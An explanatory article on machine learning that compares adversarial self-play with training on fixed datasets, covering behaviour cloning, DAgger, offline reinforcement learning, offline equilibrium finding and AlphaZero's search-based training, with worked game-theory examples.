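# Adversarial self-play training of AI agents, compared with training on fixed datasets

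## Games, policies and the two ways of training them

Adversarial self-play trains an artificial agent, such as a game-playing program, against copies of itself. The agent plays a game, adjusts according to who won, and plays again, so its opponents improve as it does. More commonly, developers train an agent on a fixed dataset. They collect a record of what other players, drivers or writers did and fit the agent to it. The agent cannot add to the record by acting. Programs that learned partly or wholly by self-play have beaten the best human players of Go. Developers first train language models to predict recorded text, and now usually follow this with training in which the model acts and receives rewards.

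The two methods teach an agent different things about its opponents. A dataset of human games shows how particular people played, including their mistakes, against the opponents they happened to meet. In pure self-play, the agent uses no human games and learns whatever works against copies of itself, and training doesn't test whether other players play the same way. How much this matters depends a good deal on the game, and explaining why requires a few terms from reinforcement learning and game theory.

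### Policies, rewards and games

An agent observes its situation, acts, and at some point receives a reward, a number that scores how well it did. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what it observes to probabilities over its actions. Game theorists call this a strategy. In a single round of rock-paper-scissors there is nothing to observe, so a policy is just three probabilities, such as 1/2 for rock, 1/4 for paper and 1/4 for scissors. The reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

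Reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat actions that are followed by higher reward. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that tries all three throws and wins most often with paper will learn to throw paper more often. In longer games the reward may arrive only at the end, and the learning algorithm has to work out which earlier actions contributed to it. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines the agent's goal as maximizing the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

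Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game, since one player's gain is the other's loss. If each player also loses a point for a draw, the game becomes general-sum. The players still compete over who wins, but their interests partly coincide because both want to avoid draws. Two players who agreed to take turns winning would each average 0, while two who throw at random would each lose an average of a third of a point per round.

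A best response is the strategy that earns the most on average against a given strategy of the other players. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, suppose a player throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper wins half the rounds against this player and loses a quarter, for an average of +1/4. Rock averages 0 and scissors −1/4, so the best response is to throw paper every time. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Rock-paper-scissors has only one Nash equilibrium, in which both players choose each throw with probability 1/3.

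Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of that standard. It is the amount a best-responding opponent gains beyond the value of the game, which is what the opponent would earn if both sides played the equilibrium. In symbols:

exploitability(π) = max over π′ of u(π′, π) − v

Here u(π′, π) is the opponent's average payoff from playing π′ against π, and v is the value of the game to the opponent, which is 0 in rock-paper-scissors. The half-rock player has an exploitability of 1/4, a player who always throws rock has 1, and the equal mix has 0.

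In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. Because the opponent's gain is the player's loss, this guarantees the player a minimum average result against every possible opponent, including ones the player has never met. The strategy may still fail to take advantage of weak opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, the equal mix only breaks even on average against someone who always throws rock, whom a player throwing paper would beat every time. Safety against the worst opponent and success in exploiting a weak one are separate goals, and an agent can be good at one and poor at the other. Zhang and colleagues point out that computing an equilibrium is generally intractable in complex games, so in practice training can at best approximate one. The guarantee no longer holds with more than two players or in general-sum games.

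### Learning from a record and learning from copies

A fixed dataset is a record of examples that someone collected before training began. The simplest way to use one is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict the action recorded in each situation. The algorithm adjusts the policy π to maximize the sum of log π(a | o) over all recorded pairs of an observation o and an action a, regardless of whether the actions led to a win. Given a long record of the half-rock player, it produces a policy that throws rock about half the time and has the same exploitability of about 1/4.

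Offline reinforcement learning uses the rewards in the dataset as well as the actions, and looks for the policy that would have earned the most, without any new interaction. Suppose the recorded opponents threw scissors half the time, and rock and paper a quarter of the time each. Rock then earned an average of 1/4 per round, more than either alternative, so a simple offline learner will choose rock every time. This policy is a best response to the recorded opponents, who cannot react to it, but it loses every round to anyone who always throws paper. Its exploitability is therefore 1, which is worse than the clone's.

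In self-play, the opponents are current or past copies of the learning agent, so they change as it changes. If its policy drifts towards rock, it soon meets copies that also throw more rock. Paper then starts to win more often, and the drift reverses. Depending on the training method, the policy may settle near an equal mix of rock, paper and scissors or keep cycling between them.

Researchers use the term "self-play" loosely. OpenAI Five, a system for the team video game Dota 2, played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past versions, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Some researchers also use the term for two different agents that train against each other. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which one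 agent's policy stays fixed while the other agent adapts to it, and then they swap roles. Keeping one policy fixed helps because the environment looks unstable to an agent whose opponent is also learning.

The meaning of "self-play" is even less clear for tasks with only one player. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of methods that combine neural networks with search, suggests that the field may lack an accepted definition. In some of the work it covers, a policy competes with the results of its own earlier version. Other papers claim to use self-play without obviously doing so. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) distinguishes self-play from retraining a model on its own outputs, because such retraining does not rely on a game with several players.

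### Three differences in one comparison

Developers who choose between self-play and a fixed dataset are deciding where the data come from, what the training rewards, and whether the agent faces an opponent that adapts. Behaviour cloning and self-play are opposites on all three, and several widely used methods fall in between.

| Method | Where the data come from | What training rewards | Does an opponent adapt? |
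|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | A fixed record | Matching the recorded action | No |
| Offline reinforcement learning | A fixed record that includes rewards | High reward, as estimated from the record | No |
| Next-word prediction | A fixed body of text | Matching the next word in the text | No |
| Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers | The model's own attempts | A correct answer | No, there is no opponent |
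| Generative adversarial networks | Fixed examples plus the generator's output | Fooling the other network, or not being fooled by it | Yes, a different network |
| Self-play | Games that the learner plays | Winning | Yes, a copy of the learner |

Next-word prediction, the first stage in training a language model, is close to behaviour cloning with words as the actions. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* takes roughly this view, treating the people who wrote the text as the agents, the internet as a record of their actions, and the trained model as able to imitate many of them.

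Reinforcement learning on checkable answers is part of post-training, the training that a language model receives after learning to predict text. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a piece of code, a program checks the result, and the algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely. As in self-play, the learner generates its own data and is rewarded for success. But a mathematics problem does not adapt to the model, as an opponent does. Good results from this kind of training are therefore evidence for learning by doing, and only little evidence about the value of an opponent.

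Generative adversarial networks involve an opponent but no game, and the aim is still to match a fixed set of examples. One network, the generator, produces imitations (of photographs, say) while another tries to tell them from real examples, and each improves in response to the other. *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning and games (Plaat, 2020), relates these networks to self-play because in both, the learner gets easy examples first and harder ones later, as an initially weak opponent improves along with it.

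In adversarial self-play, the adversary is an opposing player that can affect the learner only through the moves the game allows. The word "adversarial" distinguishes this training from cooperative self-play, in which copies of an agent play together towards a shared goal. It is easy to confuse this use of the word with another common one in machine learning, the adversarial attack, which often involves altering an input, such as a few pixels of a photograph, so that a classifier mislabels it.

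The three differences usually occur together, so a contest between a self-play agent and an imitator rarely shows which of them mattered. For example, *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) compares Neurogammon, a backgammon program that Tesauro had trained on recorded expert games, with his later program TD-Gammon, which learned by playing itself. TD-Gammon is a neural network that takes in a board position and estimates the chance of each possible result. During training it played both sides, scoring every legal move and choosing the one with the best expected outcome for the side to move. After each move, the learning algorithm adjusted the network to bring its previous estimate closer to its next one. At the end of the game, the actual result replaced the next estimate. The network began with random weights, and its early games could last several hundred or even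 several thousand moves, compared with the usual 50 or 60 in games between people.

Neurogammon, which used hand-crafted features that encoded concepts used by experts, won the backgammon championship at the 1989 International Computer Olympiad. A self-taught network with only the raw board as input reached about the same strength after 200,000 games. When Tesauro also gave it Neurogammon's features, the network overtook Neurogammon and every other backgammon program of the time.

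That is good evidence for the package, since the two programs now had the same expert features. It does not show how much each part of the package contributed, because TD-Gammon had a practically unlimited supply of positions, a reward for winning and an opponent that improved, and Neurogammon had none of these. Tesauro also stressed that expert opinion on backgammon had changed so much over the previous 20 years that anyone copying the experts was likely to copy some of their errors.

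### From checkers to Go

Self-play is almost as old as machine learning. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours of machine time to play better checkers than the person who wrote the program. His program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum of features, such as the difference in pieces. Samuel first tried to have the program generalise from experience while playing both sides. This had little success, and he then split it into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights after each move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha collected three losses, the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero, a deliberately drastic change meant to get it out of a dead end. After 28 games the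 program was described as "a better-than-average player", although Samuel thought the learning erratic and "none too stable". He used recorded games here mostly to test how well Alpha's choices agreed with those of the masters.

TD-Gammon applied the idea to neural networks. By 1993 it had played about 1.5 million games against itself, and in a 40-game session it lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point. Go took more than two decades longer. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the top professional Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, used both methods. According to Plaat, the developers first trained a network to predict the moves in 160,000 games between strong human players, about 28 million positions, and then improved it with positions from self-play. They used 30 million self-play positions to train another network to judge who was winning. Its successor, AlphaGo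 Zero, learned from self-play alone and outperformed AlphaGo. However, the developers had also replaced AlphaGo's three networks with one and revised its search, so removing the human games may not account for all of the improvement.

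## Fitting a policy to a fixed record of play

Behaviour cloning fits a policy π to the recorded actions by minimizing a loss, a number that falls as the policy predicts the record better:

L(π) = −(1/N) · Σ log π(aᵢ | oᵢ)

Here N is the number of recorded actions, and oᵢ is what the player observed before taking action aᵢ. This loss is called cross-entropy. *Offline Equilibrium Finding* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses it to train policies that imitate players of small card games.

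Suppose the record contains the same chess position 100 times, and the players castled in 60 of the games and pushed a pawn in the other 40. A policy that castles 60% of the time has an average loss of 0.673 on these examples, compared with 0.693 for one that castles 50% of the time and 0.984 for one that castles 90% of the time. The loss is lowest when the policy matches the recorded frequencies exactly, however many actions there are. The policy with the lowest loss therefore castles 60% of the time even if castling loses the game by force. Similarly, a poker policy fitted this way bluffs as often as the recorded players did.

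Most positions in a long game never recur exactly, so a neural network has to generalize from similar ones. The record also usually combines games by many players of different strengths. Unless the inputs help identify the player, the clone imitates a mixture of them and may follow a strong player's move with a weak player's.

### How small errors compound

A clone can predict recorded actions very well and still do badly in use, because its own actions help determine which situations it meets next. For example, a clone trained on recordings of a careful driver might drift slightly towards the edge of the road, where the driver almost never went. The record contains few examples of steering back from there, so the clone's next action is more likely to be wrong too, and the car drifts further. This is a case of distribution shift, the difference between the situations seen in training and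 those met in use.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as follows:

cost of the clone ≤ cost of the expert + T²e

T is the number of steps, each of which carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and e is the clone's error rate in the situations that the expert visits. At each step, the clone has a chance of about e of making its first mistake. In the worst case, that mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar, and it receives the full penalty of 1 on every remaining step. There are at most T steps left, so the extra penalty is at most about T × e × T.

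With e = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10 points. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the expected cost would be only Te, or 0.1. A clone that never recovers from its first mistake falls between the two. About 9.5% of its runs contain a mistake, and those runs lose about half their steps on average, so the expected cost is 4.9 points. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises this nearly fourfold, to 18.8. The bound overstates the cost somewhat in this case, but the cost still grows roughly quadratically, as it does in other examples that Ross and colleagues cite.

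Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). It begins like behaviour cloning, by training a policy on situations the expert visited. The developers then let the policy act, and the expert labels the situations it reaches with the correct action. The algorithm adds these examples to the dataset, trains a new policy on all the data, and repeats the process. The learner thus gets examples of how to recover from the kinds of mistakes it makes.

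If the policy errs at rate e in the situations that it reaches itself, it loses at most uTe more points than the expert. Here u is the most points that a single wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover with the loss of one point, the bound in the example falls from 10 to 0.1. If one mistake can ruin the remaining 100 steps, u is 100 and the bound is 10 again. Steering a car around a wide track is often closer to the first case. Chess can be closer to the second, because one blunder can lose the game even if an expert plays the remaining moves.

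DAgger does not train on a fixed dataset, because the learner adds to the record by acting. It also needs an expert available throughout training, so it can't be used with most archives of old games. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a near-optimal planning program as the expert. It outperformed earlier methods in both games.

### When the quadratic cost disappears

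*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) found that the quadratic growth in error is less general than it had seemed. Earlier analyses counted the clone's mistakes one step at a time and assumed that each led to the worst possible outcome. Foster and colleagues instead analyzed whole runs, which they could do because the cloning loss uses logarithms. Adding the logarithms of the probabilities of single actions is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so minimizing the loss makes entire recorded sequences of actions as likely as possible.

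For an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation, this limits the chance that the clone departs from the expert anywhere in the run. If it never departs, it earns what the expert earns. If it does, it can lose at most R, the largest total reward available. Apart from constants, the expected shortfall is at most

R · log|Π| / n

where n is the number of recorded runs and |Π| is the number of policies that the learner chooses from. The length of the task does not appear. In a game that awards a single point for winning, R is 1, and a longer game costs no more than a short one. If every step can earn a point, R equals T and the cost grows linearly. The older analysis had an additional factor of T. If log|Π|/n is 0.001 and T is 100, the older bound is 10 points and the new one is 0.1.

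This result requires that the learner's set of policies include the expert's own and that the policy use the same parameters at every step. If each step has its own parameters, the quadratic dependence on task length returns. It can also return when the expert acts partly at random and rewards accumulate at every step, although Foster and colleagues obtain a linear dependence for such experts when mistakes are recoverable. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beamrider, which used experts trained by reinforcement learning, the clone's shortfall did not increase with task length once rewards were scaled to be comparable. Foster and colleagues still think that the instabilities other researchers have reported are likely to arise in practice, and that current theory is often too coarse to explain them.

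For games between people, the condition about random experts matters most. A pool of human players does not always take the same action in a given position, and good poker play requires randomness. The theorem also applies to a single agent whose environment responds during use as it did during recording. A game meets that requirement only while the opponents keep playing as the recorded opponents did. An opponent who studies the clone can steer it towards the positions where it copied the recorded play worst.

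### Imitators that beat their teachers

A perfect clone that samples its actions from the recorded frequencies can be, at best, roughly as good as the players it copies, because it reproduces the average play in the record, including mistakes. This limit may not hold if developers use the trained clone differently.

Suppose that in each position, 60% of players find the best move, and the rest split evenly between two different mistakes. A faithful clone finds the best move 60% of the time. If it instead always plays the move it considers most probable, it finds the best move every time and outplays everyone in the record. Developers can choose between these two ways of playing, or anything in between, by setting the temperature, τ, which replaces each probability p with one proportional to p^(1/τ). At a temperature of 1, the clone copies the recorded frequencies. At 0.5, the probability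 of the best move rises from 60% to about 82%, and near zero it approaches 100%.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in most language models, to predict the moves in games from the website Lichess between players below a certain rating. They then estimated the network's rating from games against weak settings of Stockfish, a leading chess engine. With a temperature close to zero, networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent is expected to score about 95%. But a third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass the players it was trained on. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in the data. The method cancels out mistakes that different players make in different places,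 but it can't correct a mistake that most of them share.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, a follow-up by Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), describes two more ways a model can surpass its sources. It can learn which expert to follow on which subject, or combine facts that no single expert knew together. The study used simulated experts who each knew part of an artificial body of facts, so it is evidence that such gains are possible, but weaker evidence that they are common in records of play.

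Lowering the temperature can also make a player much worse. A low-temperature clone of the half-rock player in rock-paper-scissors throws rock every time, which raises its exploitability from 1/4 to 1. Removing variation helps when a position has one best move and departures from it are mistakes, but in games where players have to be unpredictable, some of the variation is part of the strategy.

Another way past the ceiling is to keep the recorded positions but replace the recorded moves with an engine's evaluations. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) at DeepMind took 10 million human games from Lichess and had the Stockfish engine estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, at 50 milliseconds per estimate. This gave about 15 billion labelled examples, which would take a single copy of Stockfish nearly 24 years to produce. They trained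 a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the estimates. To choose a move, the network scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest score, without looking ahead at possible replies. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

The network was far stronger than most of the people whose games supplied its positions, but weaker than Stockfish, the chess program that labeled those positions. It also had trouble finishing some games that it was clearly winning, because many moves had almost the same estimated chance of success. The experiment shows that a fixed dataset can produce very strong play if the labels are good enough. Stockfish searches through enormous numbers of positions, so it had done much of the work of finding good moves before training began.

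### Learning from the recorded results

Offline reinforcement learning can improve on the recorded players without examples of stronger play, because it uses the rewards in the record. Suppose one player opens well but plays the endgame badly, while another does the opposite. Behaviour cloning copies a mixture of their strengths and weaknesses. An offline learner can work backwards from the results to estimate how much each action tends to earn in each situation, then combine the first player's opening with the second player's endgame. The resulting policy may be better than either player, even though the record contains no complete game of that quality.

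The main danger is that the estimates are least reliable for rare actions. *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how distribution shift can lead the learner to overestimate the value of actions that the dataset represents poorly. A learner that picks the action with the highest estimate will often pick one that did well a few times by luck. In self-play, the agent would try the action, lose, and correct its estimate, but an offline learner cannot try it.

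Researchers therefore subtract a margin from each action's estimated value, and make it larger for actions with fewer examples. They call this principle pessimism. Suppose one action earned an average of 0.8 in 4 recorded games, and another earned 0.5 in 400. With a margin of 1/√N, where N is the number of examples, the first estimate falls to 0.3 and the second to 0.45, so the learner chooses the second. According to *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022), earlier work had shown that for an agent acting alone, a pessimistic learner can find a near-optimal policy if the data cover the optimal policy, even if they cover little else.

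*AlphaStar Unplugged*, by Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) at DeepMind, is probably the largest test of these methods in a competitive game. It compares behaviour cloning with several forms of offline reinforcement learning in StarCraft II, a video game in which players manage armies and economies in real time and can see only part of the map. The dataset contains about 1.4 million games between people in roughly the top fifth of players. One of the more successful approaches started with a clone of the human players. A second network then learned to estimate the chance of winning from each situation, and training made an action more likely if the player's prospects turned out better than the estimate.

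The second network estimated results for the recorded players' way of playing, which kept the new policy from relying on predictions about very different play. The best agents trained this way won 90% of games against the clone that DeepMind had published with its original AlphaStar system, which is good evidence that offline training can produce much stronger agents than earlier cloning had. The comparison does not isolate the benefit of using rewards, because the agents came from separate projects and differed in other ways. A high win rate against a fixed opponent also does not measure how exploitable an agent is. Testing that would require training an opponent specifically to beat it.

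Li and colleagues illustrate the remaining problem with a table tennis player who prepares for a match by watching recordings of an opponent. The player could work out the best response to the recorded play, but the opponent may play differently in the match. A safer plan is to look for an equilibrium strategy, a task Li and colleagues call "offline equilibrium finding". This task requires different data, and some records do not contain enough information to solve it.

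### Two games that produce the same record

Cui and Du prove this with two very small games. In each game, both players choose one of two actions at the same time, and the game ends. The first player wants a high payoff and the second wants a low one, so the games are zero-sum. The table gives the payoff for each combination of actions.

| | Second player chooses b₁ | Second player chooses b₂ |
|---|---|---|
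| First player chooses a₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| First player chooses a₂ | 0 in game 1, 1 in game 2 | 0.75 |

In game 1, the only equilibrium is a₁ against b₁, where the payoff is 0.25. The first player, who wants a high payoff, would lower it to 0 by switching to a₂, and the second player, who wants a low payoff, would raise it to 0.5 by switching to b₂. In game 2, the only equilibrium is a₂ against b₂, where the payoff is 0.75. The first player would lower it to 0.5 by switching to a₁, and the second player would raise it to 1 by switching to b₁.

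Suppose the record contains any number of rounds of the other three combinations, but none of a₂ against b₁. The two games then produce the same record, which includes the equilibrium of each game. More data of the same kind would not help, because an algorithm given this record must produce the same strategies for both games, and those strategies can't be right for both.

Cui and Du measure how wrong they must be with the duality gap, the sum of the two players' exploitabilities. It equals the first player's payoff from best responding to the second player's strategy, minus the first player's payoff when the second player best responds to the first player's strategy. The gap is zero at an equilibrium.

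Suppose the algorithm tells the first player to choose a₁ with probability p and the second player to choose b₁ with probability q. In game 1, a first player who always chooses a₁ gets 0.5 − 0.25q against the recommended strategy, and a second player who always chooses b₁ holds the recommended strategy to 0.25p. A best response does at least as well as these replies, so

gap in game 1 ≥ 0.5 − (p + q)/4

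In game 2, a first player who always chooses a₂ gets 0.75 + 0.25q, and a second player who always chooses b₂ holds the payoff to 0.75 − 0.25p. This gives

gap in game 2 ≥ (p + q)/4

The two lower bounds add up to 0.5 whatever p and q are, so the gap must be at least 0.25 in one of the games, and no algorithm can guarantee less. One way to achieve this minimum is to have both players choose at random with equal probability. The gap is then exactly 0.25 in each game, and each player's strategy contributes 0.125.

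### Covering the deviations

The missing combination matters because it is a deviation from equilibrium by one player. In game 1, a₁ is the right choice against b₁ only because a₂ would do worse, and the record doesn't show how a₂ does against b₁. In game 2, the same gap means the record doesn't show what would happen if the second player switched from b₂ to b₁. *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration* (2022), which reached a similar result at about the same time, explains more generally that a learner needs information about the alternatives to check that a strategy is a best response.

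Cui and Du turn this into a condition called unilateral concentration. For some equilibrium (μ*, ν*), the data must cover μ* against every strategy of the second player, and ν* against every strategy of the first. The data need not show what happens when both players deviate at once. If each player has ten actions and the equilibrium uses one action each, the data must cover 19 of the 100 combinations. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium uses every throw, so the data must cover all nine combinations. Cui and Du show that no weaker condition on coverage is enough in general, since their two games violate it by only one deviation.

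When the condition holds, a pessimistic algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium. It works backwards from the last step of the game. For the first player it lowers each estimated payoff by a margin that depends on how few examples there are, and for the second player it raises the payoff in the same way, so each side plans against an unfavourable version of the game. It then solves the two versions and takes the first player's strategy from one and the second player's from the other. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the gap is at most

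√(C* · S · A · B · H³ / n)

where S is the number of situations, A and B are the numbers of actions, H is the number of steps and n is the number of recorded games. Four times as many games halve the bound. C* measures how thinly the data cover the deviations. It is the largest ratio between how often a deviation would lead to some situation and pair of actions and how often the record contains them, so it becomes infinite if a relevant combination is missing.

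This condition is hardly ever met in large games. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes full coverage of any policy and its one-sided deviations as infeasible in such games. Its method looks for strategies that seem hard to exploit based on the record, and prefers those with less uncertainty. This is a sensible way to use incomplete data, but the guarantee no longer holds.

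A record of expert play may be particularly poor for this purpose, because experts avoid the bad moves whose consequences the learner needs to know. An agent trained by self-play can try those moves itself.

### Hidden information

Many games also hide information from each player, such as the opponent's cards. For these games, Li and colleagues use a method that first trains a network to predict the next situation and the rewards after each action. It then runs an existing equilibrium-finding algorithm on this learned model as if it were the real game.

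They show that data covering every one-sided deviation are not enough for their method. In their counterexample, the data meet Cui and Du's condition but omit an outcome that occurs only if both players leave the equilibrium, so the network has to estimate that payoff without data. If it estimates a draw, for example, a second pair of strategies looks like an equilibrium in the model but is not one in the real game, and the algorithm may choose it. To be sure of finding an equilibrium, their method needs data on every action in every situation.

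This negative result applies only to Li and colleagues' family of algorithms, and they suggest that a more powerful algorithm might succeed. They also argue that one-sided coverage is enough if the recorded part of the game has only one equilibrium. A pessimistic method would have avoided the false equilibrium in their example, because it would have assumed a bad outcome wherever the payoff was missing instead of accepting the network's estimate.

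Liu and colleagues have since developed such a method for games in which each player has private information and acts once, as in a sealed-bid auction. It learns from logs that show both players' private information, but the resulting policy uses only what one player would know. If the logs cover the one-sided deviations, the policy's exploitability falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n. They also find that hiding information changes which data are necessary, because it changes the equilibrium. In one family of games with K types of private information per player, their measure of the coverage required is 4K when information is private and 4K² when everyone sees everything, or 40 and 400 for K = 10. With data collected differently, the measure can instead be larger when information is private.

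This method needs full logs, which limits where it works. An auction platform may well have a record of what each bidder was willing to pay, but someone who collects poker hands by watching usually doesn't learn which cards the losing players folded.

Li and colleagues' experiments show that a method's performance can depend heavily on who produced the record. They used small games such as Kuhn poker, which has a deck of only three cards in its two-player form, and varied the proportions of equilibrium play and random play in the data. Behaviour cloning did well on equilibrium play and got worse as they added random games. In the two-player poker games, the method that learns a model of the game improved as they added random games, because random play eventually tries everything. Two standard offline reinforcement learning algorithms did not get close to equilibrium on any of the mixtures.

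A weighted combination of the clone and the model-based policy did best. But Li and colleagues tried eleven weights, including all clone and all model, and chose among them by measuring exploitability in the real game. The combination could therefore hardly do worse than either part, and someone with only a record of play could not have chosen the weight this way. Random data was also probably useful because these games are small. In Go or StarCraft II, random play would almost never reach the positions that matter in games between good players.

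### Copying equilibrium play

The argument from the two small games assumes that the learner isn't told how the recorded players chose their actions. If it is told that they were playing an equilibrium, it can copy them without comparing alternatives. A long record of two equilibrium players in rock-paper-scissors contains about a third of each throw, so a clone of either player will have an exploitability close to zero, even though the training used no information about who won. Li and colleagues state this as a theorem, assuming that the clone reproduces the equilibrium strategy exactly.

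In games with several steps, that assumption is stronger than it looks, because the record covers the strategy only in situations that equilibrium play reaches. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, prove that an exact copy is safe if the recorded play visits every situation in the game. If it misses some, a policy can match the record perfectly and still be highly exploitable, and its possible loss grows in proportion to the length of the game.

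*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three states. In the first, the second player chooses between a state where neither player gains or loses and a state where the two play a guessing game. The guessing game favours the first player if both play it well, so an equilibrium opponent never enters it, and the record therefore doesn't show how to play it. An opponent facing a clone can enter the guessing game anyway and exploit whatever the clone does there, though the same move would be a mistake against the player the clone copied.

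Something similar probably happens in larger games. Chess grandmasters rarely make certain opening blunders, so records of their games contain few examples of how to punish them. A policy trained to imitate those games may respond poorly when a weaker player makes one.

The number of games a clone needs therefore depends on how well the record covers the situations an opponent could steer it into, including with moves that are bad against a good player. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) gave a guarantee for behaviour cloning in terms of this coverage. Freihaut and colleagues then showed that any method that only imitates a fixed record must depend on it. If ε is the acceptable gap and C measures how poor the coverage is, the number of games must grow at least in proportion to C/ε². Behaviour cloning needs at most about C²/ε² games, apart from factors such as the length of the game, so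 a better way of imitating the same record could improve on it only to a limited extent. If an opponent can reach a situation that never appears in the record, C may be infinite, in which case no number of games is enough.

Bergerault and colleagues do obtain a guarantee for games in which each expert has a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do, because it then matters less where the opponents take the game. But rock-paper-scissors has no dominant strategy, and neither do most games in which players need to anticipate each other.

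The other solution, which DAgger uses, is to let the learner query an equilibrium player about what to do in any situation it reaches, so that it no longer depends on what the record covers. Freihaut and colleagues present an algorithm of this kind that deliberately explores the game to find situations an opponent might exploit. The number of queries it needs grows as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁸ for the best earlier method. For most games that people care about, however, no equilibrium player is available to query.

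## Training a policy against copies of itself

An agent with no expert to learn from can generate its own training examples by playing against copies of itself. There are two main ways to learn from these games. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), searches ahead before every move and trains its network to predict the search results. Policy-gradient self-play plays whole games without this search, then makes the winning side's moves more likely.

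### AlphaZero's network and search

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a single network with two outputs:

(p, v) = f(s; θ)

The input s is the position, and θ is the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The output p gives a probability for each move. The output v estimates the result for the player to move, on a scale where −1 is a loss, 0 is a draw and 1 is a win. The parameters start out random, so neither output is useful at first.

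Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which is a series of simulated continuations of the game. Each simulation starts from the current position and plays moves for both sides until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated. The network estimates v there, and the algorithm adds the estimate to a running average for every move along the way, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves. When choosing its path, a simulation favours moves that have few visits so far, a high probability from the network and a high average value. AlphaGo Zero, the Go-only program that came before AlphaZero, combined the three by picking the move a with the highest score:

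Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value of the simulations that tried move a, N(a) is the number of those simulations, and N is the total number of simulations for all moves in the position. P(a) is the probability the network gives to a. The constant c sets how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried.

Suppose the network gives a pawn move a probability of 0.8 and a knight move 0.2, and c is 1. For simplicity, suppose also that every simulation of the pawn move returns a value of 0 and every simulation of the knight move returns 0.5. The first three simulations try the pawn move because it has the higher probability. But each visit lowers the pawn move's score, so the search soon tries the knight move, which returns a higher value. After 100 simulations, the search has tried the knight move 85 times and the pawn move 15 times.

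Dividing these visit counts by their total gives the search's probabilities, π. In this example, the search changed the network's probabilities from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.15 and 0.85. During training, the program picks its move at random according to π, so the games vary.

### Why the search is a useful teacher

The search usually recommends better moves than the network alone because it examines the positions that follow. Klein's *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives the example of a well-known attack in which White sacrifices a bishop next to the opposing king. Before the sacrifice, material is equal and White seems to have only a small advantage. Searching a few moves ahead leads to positions where White has either checkmated or won material. Those positions are easy to judge, and they show that White's advantage in the original position is large.

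If the network learns to predict the result of this search, it can recognize such an attack without searching. The next search then starts with better probabilities and values, and can use its simulations to explore what the network can't yet predict.

This improvement isn't guaranteed at every move, since a search guided by inaccurate values can make a choice worse. Early in training, the only reliable values come from simulations that reach the end of a game, where the rules determine the result. So the network probably learns to judge positions near the end of the game before earlier ones.

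Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the following loss, summed over positions from the self-play games:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The first term compares the predicted result v with the actual result z. If the network predicted 0.1 and the player went on to win, the term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The second term is the cross-entropy between the search's probabilities and the network's. In the example with two moves it is 1.40, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.42 if the network matched the search exactly. The third term penalizes large parameters, which discourages the network from fitting noise in the data. The constant k sets the strength of this penalty.

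The second term is the loss used in behaviour cloning, except that the network is trained to match the search instead of a recorded player. AlphaZero therefore imitates a stronger version of itself. As in DAgger, the labels are for positions that the learner reached in its own play, but they come from the network, the rules of the game and extra computation instead of an outside expert.

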